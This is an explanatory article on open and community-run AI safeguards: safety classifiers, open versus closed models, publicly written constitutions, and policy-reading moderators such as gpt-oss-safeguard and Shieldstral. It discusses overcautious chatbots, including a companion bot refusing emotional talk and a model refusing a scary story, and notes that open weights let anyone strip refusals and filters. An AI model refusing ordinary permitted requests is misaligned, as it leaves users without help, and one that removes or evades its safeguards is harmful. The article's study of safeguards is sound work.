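# Open-source and community-driven AI safety mechanisms

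## What open and community-run safety mechanisms are

An AI safety mechanism, or safeguard, is anything that makes harm from an AI system less likely, such as a filter on what people type into a chatbot, a test before release, a written rule or a limit on who gets access. For the best-known chatbots, the company that makes the model also writes, runs and changes nearly all of its safeguards, and outsiders see little of how they work. This is called corporate-only control. The alternative is community-driven safety, in which people outside the company can inspect, change and test the safeguards and help govern them.

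Developers can release a safeguard without releasing the model it guards, and the two carry different risks. Publishing a filter may help attackers find its gaps, but making the model downloadable lets them run it without any filter.

### The layers of protection around a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that produces text from patterns learned in training. Companies use several safeguards with each model because none is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report*, an interim survey of the research for policymakers, reported that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

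The earliest layer is filtering the training data, which only the model's developer can do. Before training begins, the developer can remove material that would teach a model dangerous skills, such as papers on virology. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the full-length successor to that survey, such filtering seems to work better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours, and it is costly and error-prone on very large datasets.

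The next layer is refusal training. People rate the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they rate highly. The developer also creates attacks and trains the model to refuse them. The developer controls this layer too, but only while it keeps the model's weights private. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can remove the refusals with further training.

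The other layers work around the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes in some detail how one company runs them. Anthropic's usage policy sets out what people may and may not do with Claude. The company applies it with safety classifiers, which are separate models that label a user's input or the chatbot's output as allowed or not allowed. Anthropic's are specially prompted or further-trained versions of Claude, and several can run at once, each detecting one kind of harm. If a classifier detects a probable attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the reply.

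Monitoring covers longer stretches of use. Anthropic summarizes individual exchanges and then examines the summaries across a whole account, because an influence operation can consist of requests that each look harmless. It warns or bans accounts that break the rules. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). In the same half-year, users lodged 398,000 appeals, which Anthropic reviews itself, and the company reversed 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals. The totals combine breaches of the usage policy, the terms of service and the rules on supported regions, so the number of safety-related bans can't be determined from them.

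Some business customers that handle privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports have objected to that arrangement. They accepted that someone should review their traffic, but they did not want Anthropic to do it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes a scheme in which Anthropic employees no longer do the human review. A company can thus give up control of part of a safety layer without anyone publishing anything.

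Finally, developers decide whether to release a model, to whom, and whether to withdraw it. By late 2025, at least twelve companies had published frameworks that tie this decision to tests for dangerous capabilities. Meta's framework, for instance, rules out releasing a model in its "high" risk tier. Companies adopted these frameworks voluntarily, though California's SB 53 now sets transparency requirements for them.

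Governments can overrule a company's decisions about who may use its models. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees, and the company shut the models off for everyone. According to DW, the department lifted the controls about three weeks later. DW also reported that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

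Most of this control depends on the model staying on its maker's computers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that once the weights are public, whoever runs a copy can disable the external filters, no central party can generally monitor use, and nobody can reliably recall the copies. The effects of data filtering and refusal training remain in each copy, at least until someone retrains it, but filters and monitoring are up to whoever runs it.

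### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) sorts models by which of three components outsiders can get: the weights, the code for preparing data and training, and the training data. With a closed model, outsiders get none of these and can use the model only through its maker's app or programming interface (API), as with ChatGPT and Claude. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Open-source AI also requires the developer to release the code, and either the training data or a detailed account of how they built that data.

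The Open Source Initiative, which campaigns for open-source software, wants people to be able to use, study, modify and share a system without asking permission. Its example is Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorised and forgot it. They could not have run this experiment with the weights alone.

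Many models called open source fall short of this standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not count Meta's Llama models as open source because they have restrictive licences and come without training code. Its seven-step scale runs from models that no outsider can access to models whose weights, data and code are free of restrictions, and the border between closed and open is less sharp than the labels suggest. For example, the scale lists OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model that customers can fine-tune (train further for their own needs) through an interface, without access to the weights.

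The same labels apply to safeguards. A safety classifier is itself a model with weights, code and data, but it also applies a policy, the written rules on what counts as harmful, and a developer can publish the classifier while keeping the policy private. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) also distinguished an open model from an open system. The system is the product people use, which adds an interface, logs and often a moderation filter to the model. They treated safeguards as an attribute of the whole system because, they argued, a model alone lacks the context to judge whether a request is dangerous.

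### Four combinations of model and safeguard

The model and the safeguard can each be open or closed, which gives four combinations. When Claude runs behind Anthropic's own classifiers, both are closed. Outsiders can read what Anthropic publishes about the classifiers and probe them for weaknesses, which the company encourages through a bug bounty programme, but they cannot examine or alter them.

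A closed model can also have an open safeguard in front of it. *Guardrails*, a service from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, sits between a developer's application and a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic and checks both prompts and replies. It classifies them with Llama Guard 3 8B, whose weights Meta has published. The developer can choose to flag, ignore or block each category of harm. If the developer has set any category to block and the classifier fails to respond, the service blocks the request, according to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*. The model provider's own safeguards stay in place regardless of these settings.

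The reverse pairing puts a closed safeguard on an open model. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) gives the example of the moderation API from the French company Mistral. A developer who runs an open-weight model can send text to the API and get a verdict back without seeing the classifier. Both the model and the safeguard can also be open. For example, a developer can run OpenAI's open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b behind gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight classifier that OpenAI released for developers to use with their own rules.

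| Model and safeguard | Example | Who can inspect the safeguard | Who can change it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, closed safeguard | Claude with Anthropic's classifiers | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Closed model, open safeguard | An OpenAI or Anthropic model behind Llama Guard on Cloudflare | Anyone who downloads Llama Guard | Anyone, in their own copy; on Cloudflare, the builder sets the categories and Cloudflare picks the classifier | The application's builder, but only this outer filter |
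| Open model, closed safeguard | An open-weight model with Mistral's moderation API | Mistral | Mistral | Whoever runs the model, by no longer calling the service |
| Open model, open safeguard | gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-safeguard | Anyone | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it |

Who can inspect or change a safeguard depends mainly on whether the safeguard is open. Whoever runs the model can turn it off. A developer with the model's weights can drop Mistral's private filter as easily as OpenAI's public one, whereas Meta's publication of Llama Guard gave nobody a way to turn off the protections inside Claude. In all four cases, chat users can't turn off the safeguards unless they also run the model or the application's builder lets them.

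A developer can release a safety tool openly and still keep its own safety rules private. Pistilli and Kaffee note in *Toward Community-Governed Safety* that OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard but not the policies that guide its own safety systems. People outside OpenAI can write different rules for their own copies, but this gives them no say in the rules for ChatGPT.

### From open-source software to the Columbia Convenings

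These mechanisms are inspired by open-source software, where strangers read, repair and reuse one another's code. Security specialists had already argued for decades over whether to publish tools that both attackers and defenders can use. François and colleagues quote staff of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, who describe a general consensus that the benefit to defenders outweighs the harm adversaries can do with published tools, because many adversaries will get the tools anyway.

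Advocates took the argument to AI policy in October 2023, just before the UK's AI Safety Summit, with an open letter, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. According to Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote*, Camille François of Columbia University drafted it with Mark Surman and Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla. Its 1,821 signatories acknowledged that malicious people could abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers could deploy them badly. But they said the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect people "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

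The letter's signatories included the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and people from Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. All three companies had a business interest in the outcome. The letter states principles and contains no measurements. It does not settle what "open" should mean, and the signatories acknowledged that they differed on this.

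Mozilla and Columbia's Institute of Global Politics took up that question in two workshops, the Columbia Convenings. According to Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI*, the first brought together over 40 researchers and practitioners on 29 February 2024 to work out what openness should mean for AI. That workshop led to the framework by Basdevant and colleagues.

The second, in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, focused on safety. Twelve people first spent six weeks on a 40-page background paper. More than 45 people, including staff of Google DeepMind and Meta, then met to map the available safety tools and draft a research agenda for the French government's AI Action Summit of February 2025. According to Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*, participants objected that companies often define harm narrowly and play down wider social effects when preparing to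 launch a product, and they wanted affected communities to help shape safety tools. They did not think the open tools were ready. François and colleagues list a shortage of multilingual tests and limited defences for AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text.

### The complaint about paternalism

Giada Pistilli, Hugging Face's principal ethicist, later made the case in terms of the individual user. In her essay *Preserving Agency* (29 September 2025), she objected to a top-down pattern in which experts identify the risks, engineers build the safeguards and users receive a protected product.

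Pistilli gives the example of a companion chatbot that refuses to discuss emotions and tells any user who expresses a feeling to seek professional help. Its designers want to prevent unhealthy dependence, but a user who only wanted to complain about a stressful day gets the same response. Pistilli would prefer the chatbot to explain that it processes language patterns and does not truly understand emotions, and then offer to continue within those limits. The user could then decide what kind of conversation would help.

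Pistilli argues that this kind of paternalism can defeat its own purpose. Users may conclude that the system does not trust their judgement, and frequent interruptions without a clear explanation reduce their confidence in it. A uniform rule designed for the most vulnerable also restricts everyone else. The response someone in crisis needs may feel intrusive to someone who wants casual conversation.

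In the essay, Pistilli proposes open-source development as the remedy, arguing that transparency would let people learn from safeguards by seeing how a system reaches its safety decisions. Diverse participation would make the protections fit many communities instead of the assumptions of a single group. Pistilli also wants users to help decide which limits feel helpful and which feel intrusive, and communities to revise safeguards as they learn from use and recombine the parts to suit themselves. The subtitle sets community against "corporate control", but Pistilli acknowledged when announcing the essay on Hugging Face that top-down measures will still be necessary in some cases.

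A closed company can fix the companion chatbot on its own. Anthropic says it tried something similar by working with ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, on how Claude should respond to talk of self-harm, so that the model would not simply refuse to engage. Pistilli also wants users to help decide where the limits lie. Publishing a safeguard does not guarantee them that role either, because it first gives control to the developers who build the applications.

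## How communities write the rules a safeguard enforces

Developers use two kinds of written rules. One kind describes how a model should behave, and the company trains the model to follow it. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are examples. The other kind is the policy that a safety classifier applies to messages while the model is in use. A community can write either kind. It needs the company's cooperation to train a closed model on its rules, but anyone who runs an open classifier can give it a new policy.

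Organisers usually turn public opinion into rules in six steps. They choose participants, collect statements from them, and let them vote on each other's statements. They then look for statements that different groups support, rewrite those as instructions, and train or prompt a model with those instructions.

Governments involved the public in writing rules before AI companies did. *AI-Voyager* (2026), which presents a tool for public comment on AI laws, mentions that Finland gathered ideas from the public for its off-road traffic law. Taiwan's vTaiwan process used Polis, an online voting tool that maps opinion groups and looks for statements they agree on.

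### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that brings public input into AI development, used Polis to write a constitution for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes each step. The team recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but the company's tools did not let them match by race. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam.

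The researchers opened the vote with 21 statements of their own, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things." Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add statements for others to judge. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

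A simple majority count would have let the larger camp decide. Polis instead sorts participants into groups by how they vote, and in this case it found two. The researchers then gave each statement *s* a score called group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies the estimated chance that a member of one group agrees by the same chance for the other group:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

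Suppose group A has 700 members and group B has 300. If 95% of A and 30% of B support a rule, three-quarters of all participants support it, but it scores only about 0.29. A rule that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74.

The second of these rules would have passed, because the cut-off was 0.723. The researchers set it by taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95, the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. Matching that number made the training method more likely to work without changes, but nobody had voted on how long the constitution should be. The researchers then merged overlapping statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished text had 75 principles.

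The training method, Constitutional AI, has two stages. In the first, the model revises its own answers to fit the principles and is trained on the revisions. In the second, it produces pairs of answers, and an AI model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. Those choices replace human ratings in further training. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

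### How the public's rules differed from the company's

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public put more emphasis on balanced, factual answers and accessibility for disabled people. Over half of the public's principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused more on discouraging bad behaviour. Some of Anthropic's principles had no close match in the public text, including one against implying medical authority and one favouring answers suitable for children.

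The measured effects were modest. The two models scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and human ratings of their helpfulness did not differ significantly. The clearest gain was on BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer it. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias in all nine categories, and the difference was comparatively large for disability.

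The raters also compared the models for harm, and the scores differed by 22 points, which was just statistically significant. Huang and colleagues call this score "harmlessness" in their text, which would favour Anthropic's rules, but "harmfulness" in their table, which would favour the public's. The experiment is therefore better evidence about bias than about safety in general.

Some rules had effects that voters may not have wanted. One principle favoured the "least scary" response, and the model trained on it refused when the researchers asked for a very scary story about death. The model trained on Anthropic's rules wrote one. Participants had voted on abstract statements without seeing examples of how a model might apply them.

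The researchers had no direct measure of whether the model obeyed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. The public's text clearly changed the model, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model now does what the public voted for.

### Public input in 2025 and 2026

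OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge examples instead of abstract statements. About a third of them lived in the United States. Each participant read between five and twenty prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. Participants had to read English but could write their explanations in their own language.

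The researchers then used an AI model to rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

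According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the popular proposals that OpenAI did not adopt would have allowed tailored political content and erotica for adults. OpenAI says its reviewers considered dangers that do not appear in single answers, such as mass political manipulation. This is a fair point, because a survey participant who ranks four replies to one prompt has little reason to consider the effect of a campaign sending a million of them.

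The Collective Intelligence Project has meanwhile moved towards larger and more international work. Its review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, reports six rounds of structured discussion with more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries. The project also asked about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives to define political bias in AI. They produced 400 test prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, with over 70% agreement across the political groups.

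The Collective Intelligence Project's largest project outside the United States is Samiksha, which it runs in India with Microsoft Research and Karya, an organisation with a network of data workers across the country. According to the project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, staff first interviewed civil society organisations in fields such as healthcare, education and agriculture about what people there might ask a chatbot. Karya's workers, who know the local languages, helped expand the findings into more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages. The workers then compared several models' answers, making over 100,000 evaluations by hand, and the domain experts checked a sample of their judgements.

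The communities had more influence over Samiksha's questions than over its marking scheme, because the project's staff set the criteria of clarity, relevance, accuracy and conciseness. Samiksha produces tests rather than rules for a filter to enforce. A developer can use the tests to learn that a model gives poor advice in Hindi, but the developer decides whether to fix it.

A community has more control when it owns the model. *AI as commons* (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025) describes Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori media organisation in New Zealand. With the community's consent, it collected 310 hours of recordings from 2,500 people in ten days and trained a Māori-language model on its own hardware. It also wrote a licence to stop others from using the data against the community. The licence governs how outsiders use the recordings, not how the model should behave, so Te Hiku is better evidence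 that a small community can run its own AI than that it can write good safety rules.

### The argument from diversity

The practical case for involving communities is that harms depend on context, people outside the company know about contexts its designers miss, and someone can turn that knowledge into rules.

François and colleagues point out that people would accept a drastically different level of harm from an AI system in education than in healthcare. They conclude that nobody can vouch for a system's safety without knowing its intended use. They also criticise existing taxonomies of harm, the lists that companies and researchers use to decide what to test and filter. These lists probably over-represent developers' views and are too general to cover the circumstances of particular communities.

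François and colleagues add that discussions of safety focus on an AI system's users and neglect other people its decisions affect. They compare this to car standards that protect the driver and ignore pedestrians. Their examples include people whom the police or a benefits office assess with an algorithm. Workers and patients can be in the same position when a hospital adopts an AI system. François and colleagues say that the people most exposed to the risks have often identified them but have no part in development.

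Some rules depend little on context, however. Hardly any community wants a chatbot to help someone abuse children. In the American experiment, votes on most statements were lopsided. The median statement scored 0.25 on a scale where 0 means that everyone votes the same way and 1 means an even split. These votes seem to weaken the premise, although Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. For example, people who vote for "respectful" answers may disagree about whether a particular joke about religion is respectful.

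The Collective Intelligence Project illustrates the claim that designers miss things with an imagined conversation. A woman in India writes to a chatbot in a mixture of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her. She wants to be safe but does not want him jailed. The chatbot replies in English with a section of the domestic violence law and tells her where to complain. The answer is legally correct and would probably pass most tests, but it ignores her dilemma. A reply based on a helpline counsellor's experience would offer her a confidential number to call in her own language. Legal organisations would add that, without jailing her husband, a court can order him not to hurt her.

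Filters have shown similar gaps. Early versions of Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, gave higher scores to comments containing words such as "Muslim" or "gay", even when the comments were neutral or supportive, because those words had often appeared in abusive comments in the training data. Most of the open filters that François and colleagues compared worked only in English.

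Advocates sometimes claim more for community-written rules than these examples support. The people who know most about a harm are those who have experienced it or who help its victims, such as helpline counsellors, and a representative sample may include very few of them. The American sample asked for answers that were more "convenient", "worthwhile" and "creative", which Anthropic's staff could have thought of themselves.

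Communities find it even harder to turn their knowledge into rules. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams often struggle to translate safety goals into precise rules. In OpenAI's survey, a researcher inferred from participants' explanations that they would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference. François and colleagues suggest that examples of good answers may shape a model better than a written constitution, though communities would find them harder to produce.

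Even if all three premises hold, they only give a company reason to consult communities, and it could still make every decision itself. François and colleagues therefore add two arguments about power: outside input can offset the company's conflicts of interest, and the people a system affects should have a voice in how it works.

Lina Srivastava argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the communities that experience AI's harms should lead its governance. One example is Electric South, an organisation that brought African artists together to write AI policies for their work in immersive media. Srivastava presents it as a model to invest in but does not report whether the policies reduced any harm.

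### When a community votes for a harmful rule

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the collective constitution involves a kind of majority rule. Under majority rule, the members of a forum could vote for a filter that deletes any mention of being gay. Group-aware consensus partly answers this objection by requiring a rule to have support in every group that Polis finds. But Polis forms those groups from voting patterns, so a small minority may not get its own group. If 20 gay members in a forum of 1,000 all vote against the filter, they reduce its overall approval by only two percentage points.

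Huang and colleagues would not have seen a pattern like this in their own data because they chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. They acknowledge that such an analysis could help ensure that marginalised people are adequately represented.

People outside a community have no vote on the rules it writes. Anthropic's own constitution protected outsiders more explicitly than the one the American participants produced. Anthropic's had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised societies. The participants' version had none, although the researchers had included a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives among their opening 21.

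*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to limit what a majority can do, using a Danish national model as its example. Commitments grounded in human rights would count as settled from the start. Other provisions could become "contested" if people still disagreed about values after informed discussion and their views followed their social position. The constitution would then print the minority's version next to the majority's, with equal standing. The same body would draft both, because a separate one might write the minority's version less well. Anyone could see from the record if one group kept losing.

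They also simulated a takeover attempt by hostile participants. The constitution remained stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people of good faith held 75% of the seats on the committee that made the decisions. This is reassuring about saboteurs, but less so about the forum, where most members may sincerely believe they are protecting their community.

Someone also has to decide which rights a vote cannot override. Beltoft and colleagues admit that whoever designs the procedure makes value-laden choices before anyone has authorised them to. The designers of a national model can at least borrow from existing law. But a forum that runs its own open filter can ignore the Danish procedure, so protection for its gay members would have to come from elsewhere, such as the law, the company that hosts the forum or a regulator that certifies community tools.

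### When two communities need opposite rules

A single rule may not suit both a support group for people who self-harm and a general forum with many teenage members. Members of the support group need to be able to talk about urges and relapses, while the general forum may want to hide such posts and display a helpline number.

Searching for consensus does not help much here, because it keeps only what everyone supports. In the American vote, one statement placed the common good above individual rights and another placed individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups to enter the constitution. Huang and colleagues also gave the model no guidance for when two principles conflict. The public constitution favours responses that discourage self-harm and responses that do not judge users, and a support group would quickly run into cases where these conflict.

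Separate policies work better when the communities run separate services. Each forum can give the same open classifier its own rules without having to persuade the other. François and colleagues also suggest that communities write system prompts, which are standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. These can explain a community's culture and needs without retraining. The two forums might still share some minimum rules, such as a ban on instructions for self-injury.

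This does not work as well for the default behaviour of a chatbot that millions of people use. Beltoft and colleagues write that a model could handle a contested provision by describing the range of reasonable views, following the majority's version unless a particular service calls for the minority's, or referring the matter to a person. They also allow for "underdetermined" provisions, which the constitution deliberately leaves open, for instance because countries have conflicting laws. In both cases the people who train or deploy the model make the final choice, so some of the power returns to them.

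### Who takes part, and whether it changes anything

Participants are often unrepresentative in ways that matter for safety. The American experiment excluded people who had not followed the news about AI, and OpenAI excluded people who could not read English. People in either group may encounter AI through a hospital or a benefits office without choosing to use it. For communities with little experience of AI, Huang and colleagues recommend teaching participants more about it, giving them more time to deliberate and adapting the process to their language and culture.

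Samiksha partly achieves this. It works in 11 languages, and the Collective Intelligence Project says its evaluators are paid. François and colleagues warn that unpaid participation can become free labour, and they want clear ways for people to opt in and out. But payment can also discourage people, as in research they cite where money made people less willing to donate blood.

Organisers also influence the outcome through the questions they ask. In a comment on the Collective Intelligence Project's review, Brian Charlebois complained that the project controls the topics, participants and format too tightly, which keeps many perspectives out. Charlebois was promoting a rival system with no moderation. In the American pilots, participants without example statements were often confused and made proposals unrelated to the task, which suggests that an unmoderated system would have similar problems.

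A more serious worry is that companies will consult people and then do what they had planned anyway. Beltoft and colleagues use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation" to distinguish degrees of influence. On the lowest rungs, organisers stage participation to legitimise decisions they have already made. On the middle rungs, they inform and consult people but have no duty to act on the answers. Citizens hold real power only on the upper rungs, where they share or control the decision.

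OpenAI's survey belongs in the middle. The public's preferences led to changes in the Model Spec, but OpenAI's staff chose the prompts and decided which changes to accept. The American experiment is harder to place. Participants read in the instructions that they would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab, and their votes directly determined most of the text on which the researchers trained a model. But they had no vote on whether Anthropic would use that text in a product.

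Beltoft and colleagues accept that consultation can be legitimate, but they ask organisers to say which rung they are on and why. That would be useful, because a company gets much of the public credit for "democratic" AI whether or not it has given up any control. OpenAI acknowledges that a heavily automated process may not provide enough legitimacy, and that it never asked participants whether the final amendments reflected what they meant. Asking them would be an easy improvement.

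### Open tools and private policies

In November 2025, Pistilli and Kaffee welcomed the release of gpt-oss-safeguard but argued that transparency had reached only the technical layer, because OpenAI had kept its own policies private. They argued that when a few companies design the rules in private, the companies' blind spots affect everyone and users cannot contest them. They called for shared taxonomies of risk, public registries of community-built safeguards, and governance that includes people outside the companies.

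In March 2026, OpenAI published six policies for protecting teenagers, on subjects such as graphic violence, harmful body ideals and romantic roleplay. Common Sense Media and everyone.ai advised on them. OpenAI released them through a community run by ROOST, a project that builds open-source safety tools, and invited developers to translate and extend them. Then everyone.ai wrote an initial policy of its own on exclusivity and overreliance, risks that develop over a young person's relationship with a chatbot. An outside group thus added a subject that OpenAI's first set did not cover, which is a small example of what Pistilli and Kaffee want.

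OpenAI also says that the six policies do not reflect the full extent of its internal ones. Its general principles are public, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document that people outside the company can examine and question. Anthropic likewise publishes its constitution. But these documents describe how a model should behave, and they do not include all the definitions and examples that a company's filters use for borderline messages. A survey about the Model Spec therefore does not let the public review OpenAI's filter rules or propose specific changes to them.

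## How open classifiers apply rules written by their users

A community that has agreed on rules still needs a safety classifier to apply them. The two main kinds are older classifiers trained on labelled examples and newer ones that take the written policy as input. With the newer kind, a community can change its rules without retraining the classifier.

### Learning from examples or reading the policy

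To build a traditional classifier, a developer writes a policy, has people label thousands of messages according to it, and trains a model to reproduce their labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a classifier trained this way infers the rules from what the forbidden messages have in common, without ever being given the policy. Suppose a gaming forum trains a classifier to remove posts about cheating. If the forum later wants to allow posts that report cheaters, it has to relabel its examples and train the classifier again.

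A policy-reading classifier is a language model that receives the policy and the message together. If a forum adds a sentence to its policy saying that reports of cheaters are allowed, the classifier applies the new rule to the next post. The forum still needs some labelled posts to check that the change works, but far fewer than it would need to train a classifier.

Llama Guard takes a list of harms as part of its input, but Meta trained it on one particular list. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) replaced that list with the policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard's results improved but were still worse than those of the general-purpose Llama model Meta built it from.

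### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025 in two sizes, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion weights. It accepts only text. The developer puts the policy in the system prompt and the content to classify in the user message. The model writes its reasoning about which parts of the policy apply, then gives a label in the format the developer requested. The developer can read the reasoning and set the model to reason more or less.

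The model is an open version of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner to label content according to policies it was given, rewarding it when its judgements matched those of human experts.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with ROOST, recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what is and is not allowed, and short examples close to the boundary. It also advises avoiding words such as "generally" and stating which rule applies when two conflict. Early tests suggested an ideal length of 400 to 600 tokens, or about 300 to 450 English words. By comparison, Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. A platform can split its policy by type of harm and send the model several parts at once, but OpenAI found that each extra policy slightly reduced accuracy.

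### Shieldstral

Mistral's Shieldstral, released on 4 August 2026, is much smaller, with 3 billion weights, and can also process images. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), it runs on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory, and a volunteer-run forum could plausibly afford one. Giada Pistilli, who wrote the essay against paternalistic safeguards, is a core contributor to Shieldstral.

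Shieldstral does not write out any reasoning. The developer gives it an instruction describing the context and how strict to be, a yes/no question, and the content. The software then compares how strongly the model favours "yes" and "no" as its next word:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Here *z* is the raw score the model assigns to each word. The result, *s*, equals the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the model gives "yes" a 60% chance, "no" a 20% chance and spreads the rest over other words, *s* is 0.75. By default, a value of *s* above 0.5 counts as a violation.

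Mistral's documentation for Shieldstral 1.0 3B advises developers to ask the model about one policy at a time. In one example, a user calls someone an idiot and promises they will get what is coming to them. The model scores the message 0.998 for harassment, 0.798 for threats and 0.007 for hate speech.

To teach the model to tell similar rules apart, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, had another language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one. They paired each rewritten text with a question about either rule. The correct answer was "yes" for the broken rule and "no" for the other, so Shieldstral could not succeed just by recognising that a text was unpleasant.

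### Editing a rule

Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* includes a borderline message on an educational platform for children. The table shows a shortened version of Mistral's policy next to an invented revision.

| | Mistral's policy | Invented revision |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Moderate a children's educational platform | Moderate a children's educational platform; fairy-tale monsters and mild frights are fine |
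| Question | Could this prompt produce language or themes unsuitable for under-tens? | Does this prompt ask for graphic injury, cruelty or realistic violence? |
| Message | "Tell me a scary story about monsters that eat people." | The same |
| Verdict | Score of 0.531, so flagged | Should pass, but the platform has to test it |

The platform could also let the story through by raising the threshold to 0.7, but that would make the classifier more lenient on every message under this rule, including much worse requests. The revision changes only what the platform wants to allow. Before using it, the platform should also test it on messages it still wants to block, such as a request for a story in which the monster slowly tortures a child.

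### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a classifier that seems accurate can produce more false flags than correct ones, because most messages are harmless. Suppose a forum receives 1,000,000 messages and 0.5% of them (5,000) break its rules. Its classifier catches 90% of these (4,500) and wrongly flags 2% of the rest (19,900). Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 4,500 / 24,400, or about 18%.

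The forum can improve this by sending the flagged messages to a slower model that reasons about the policy. Suppose the second model confirms 95% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones. This 10% error rate is higher than the earlier 2% because harmless messages that one classifier has already misclassified are probably harder to judge.

| Set-up | Messages the reasoning model reads | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Violations missed |
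|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier alone | 0 | 4,500 | 19,900 | 18% | 500 |
| Fast classifier, then reasoning model | 24,400 | 4,275 | 1,990 | 68% | 725 |
| Looser first filter, then reasoning model | 54,650 | 4,655 | 4,975 | 48% | 345 |

The second model removes nine-tenths of the false flags, but it cannot recover the 500 violations that the first filter missed, and it wrongly clears another 225. The last row shows the results of loosening the first filter so that it catches 98% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages. The forum misses fewer violations, but precision falls and the second model has to process more than twice as many messages.

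OpenAI uses this arrangement itself for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small classifiers pick out anything that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner examines it. Sometimes OpenAI shows the user the answer before Safety Reasoner checks it, so that the user does not have to wait.

*Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) describes open classifiers that typically take under 30 milliseconds, and a very small one that takes under 10, while a reasoning model can take several seconds. At five seconds per message, one copy of the reasoning model would need about 34 hours to work through the 24,400 flagged messages one by one, and 58 days for the full million.

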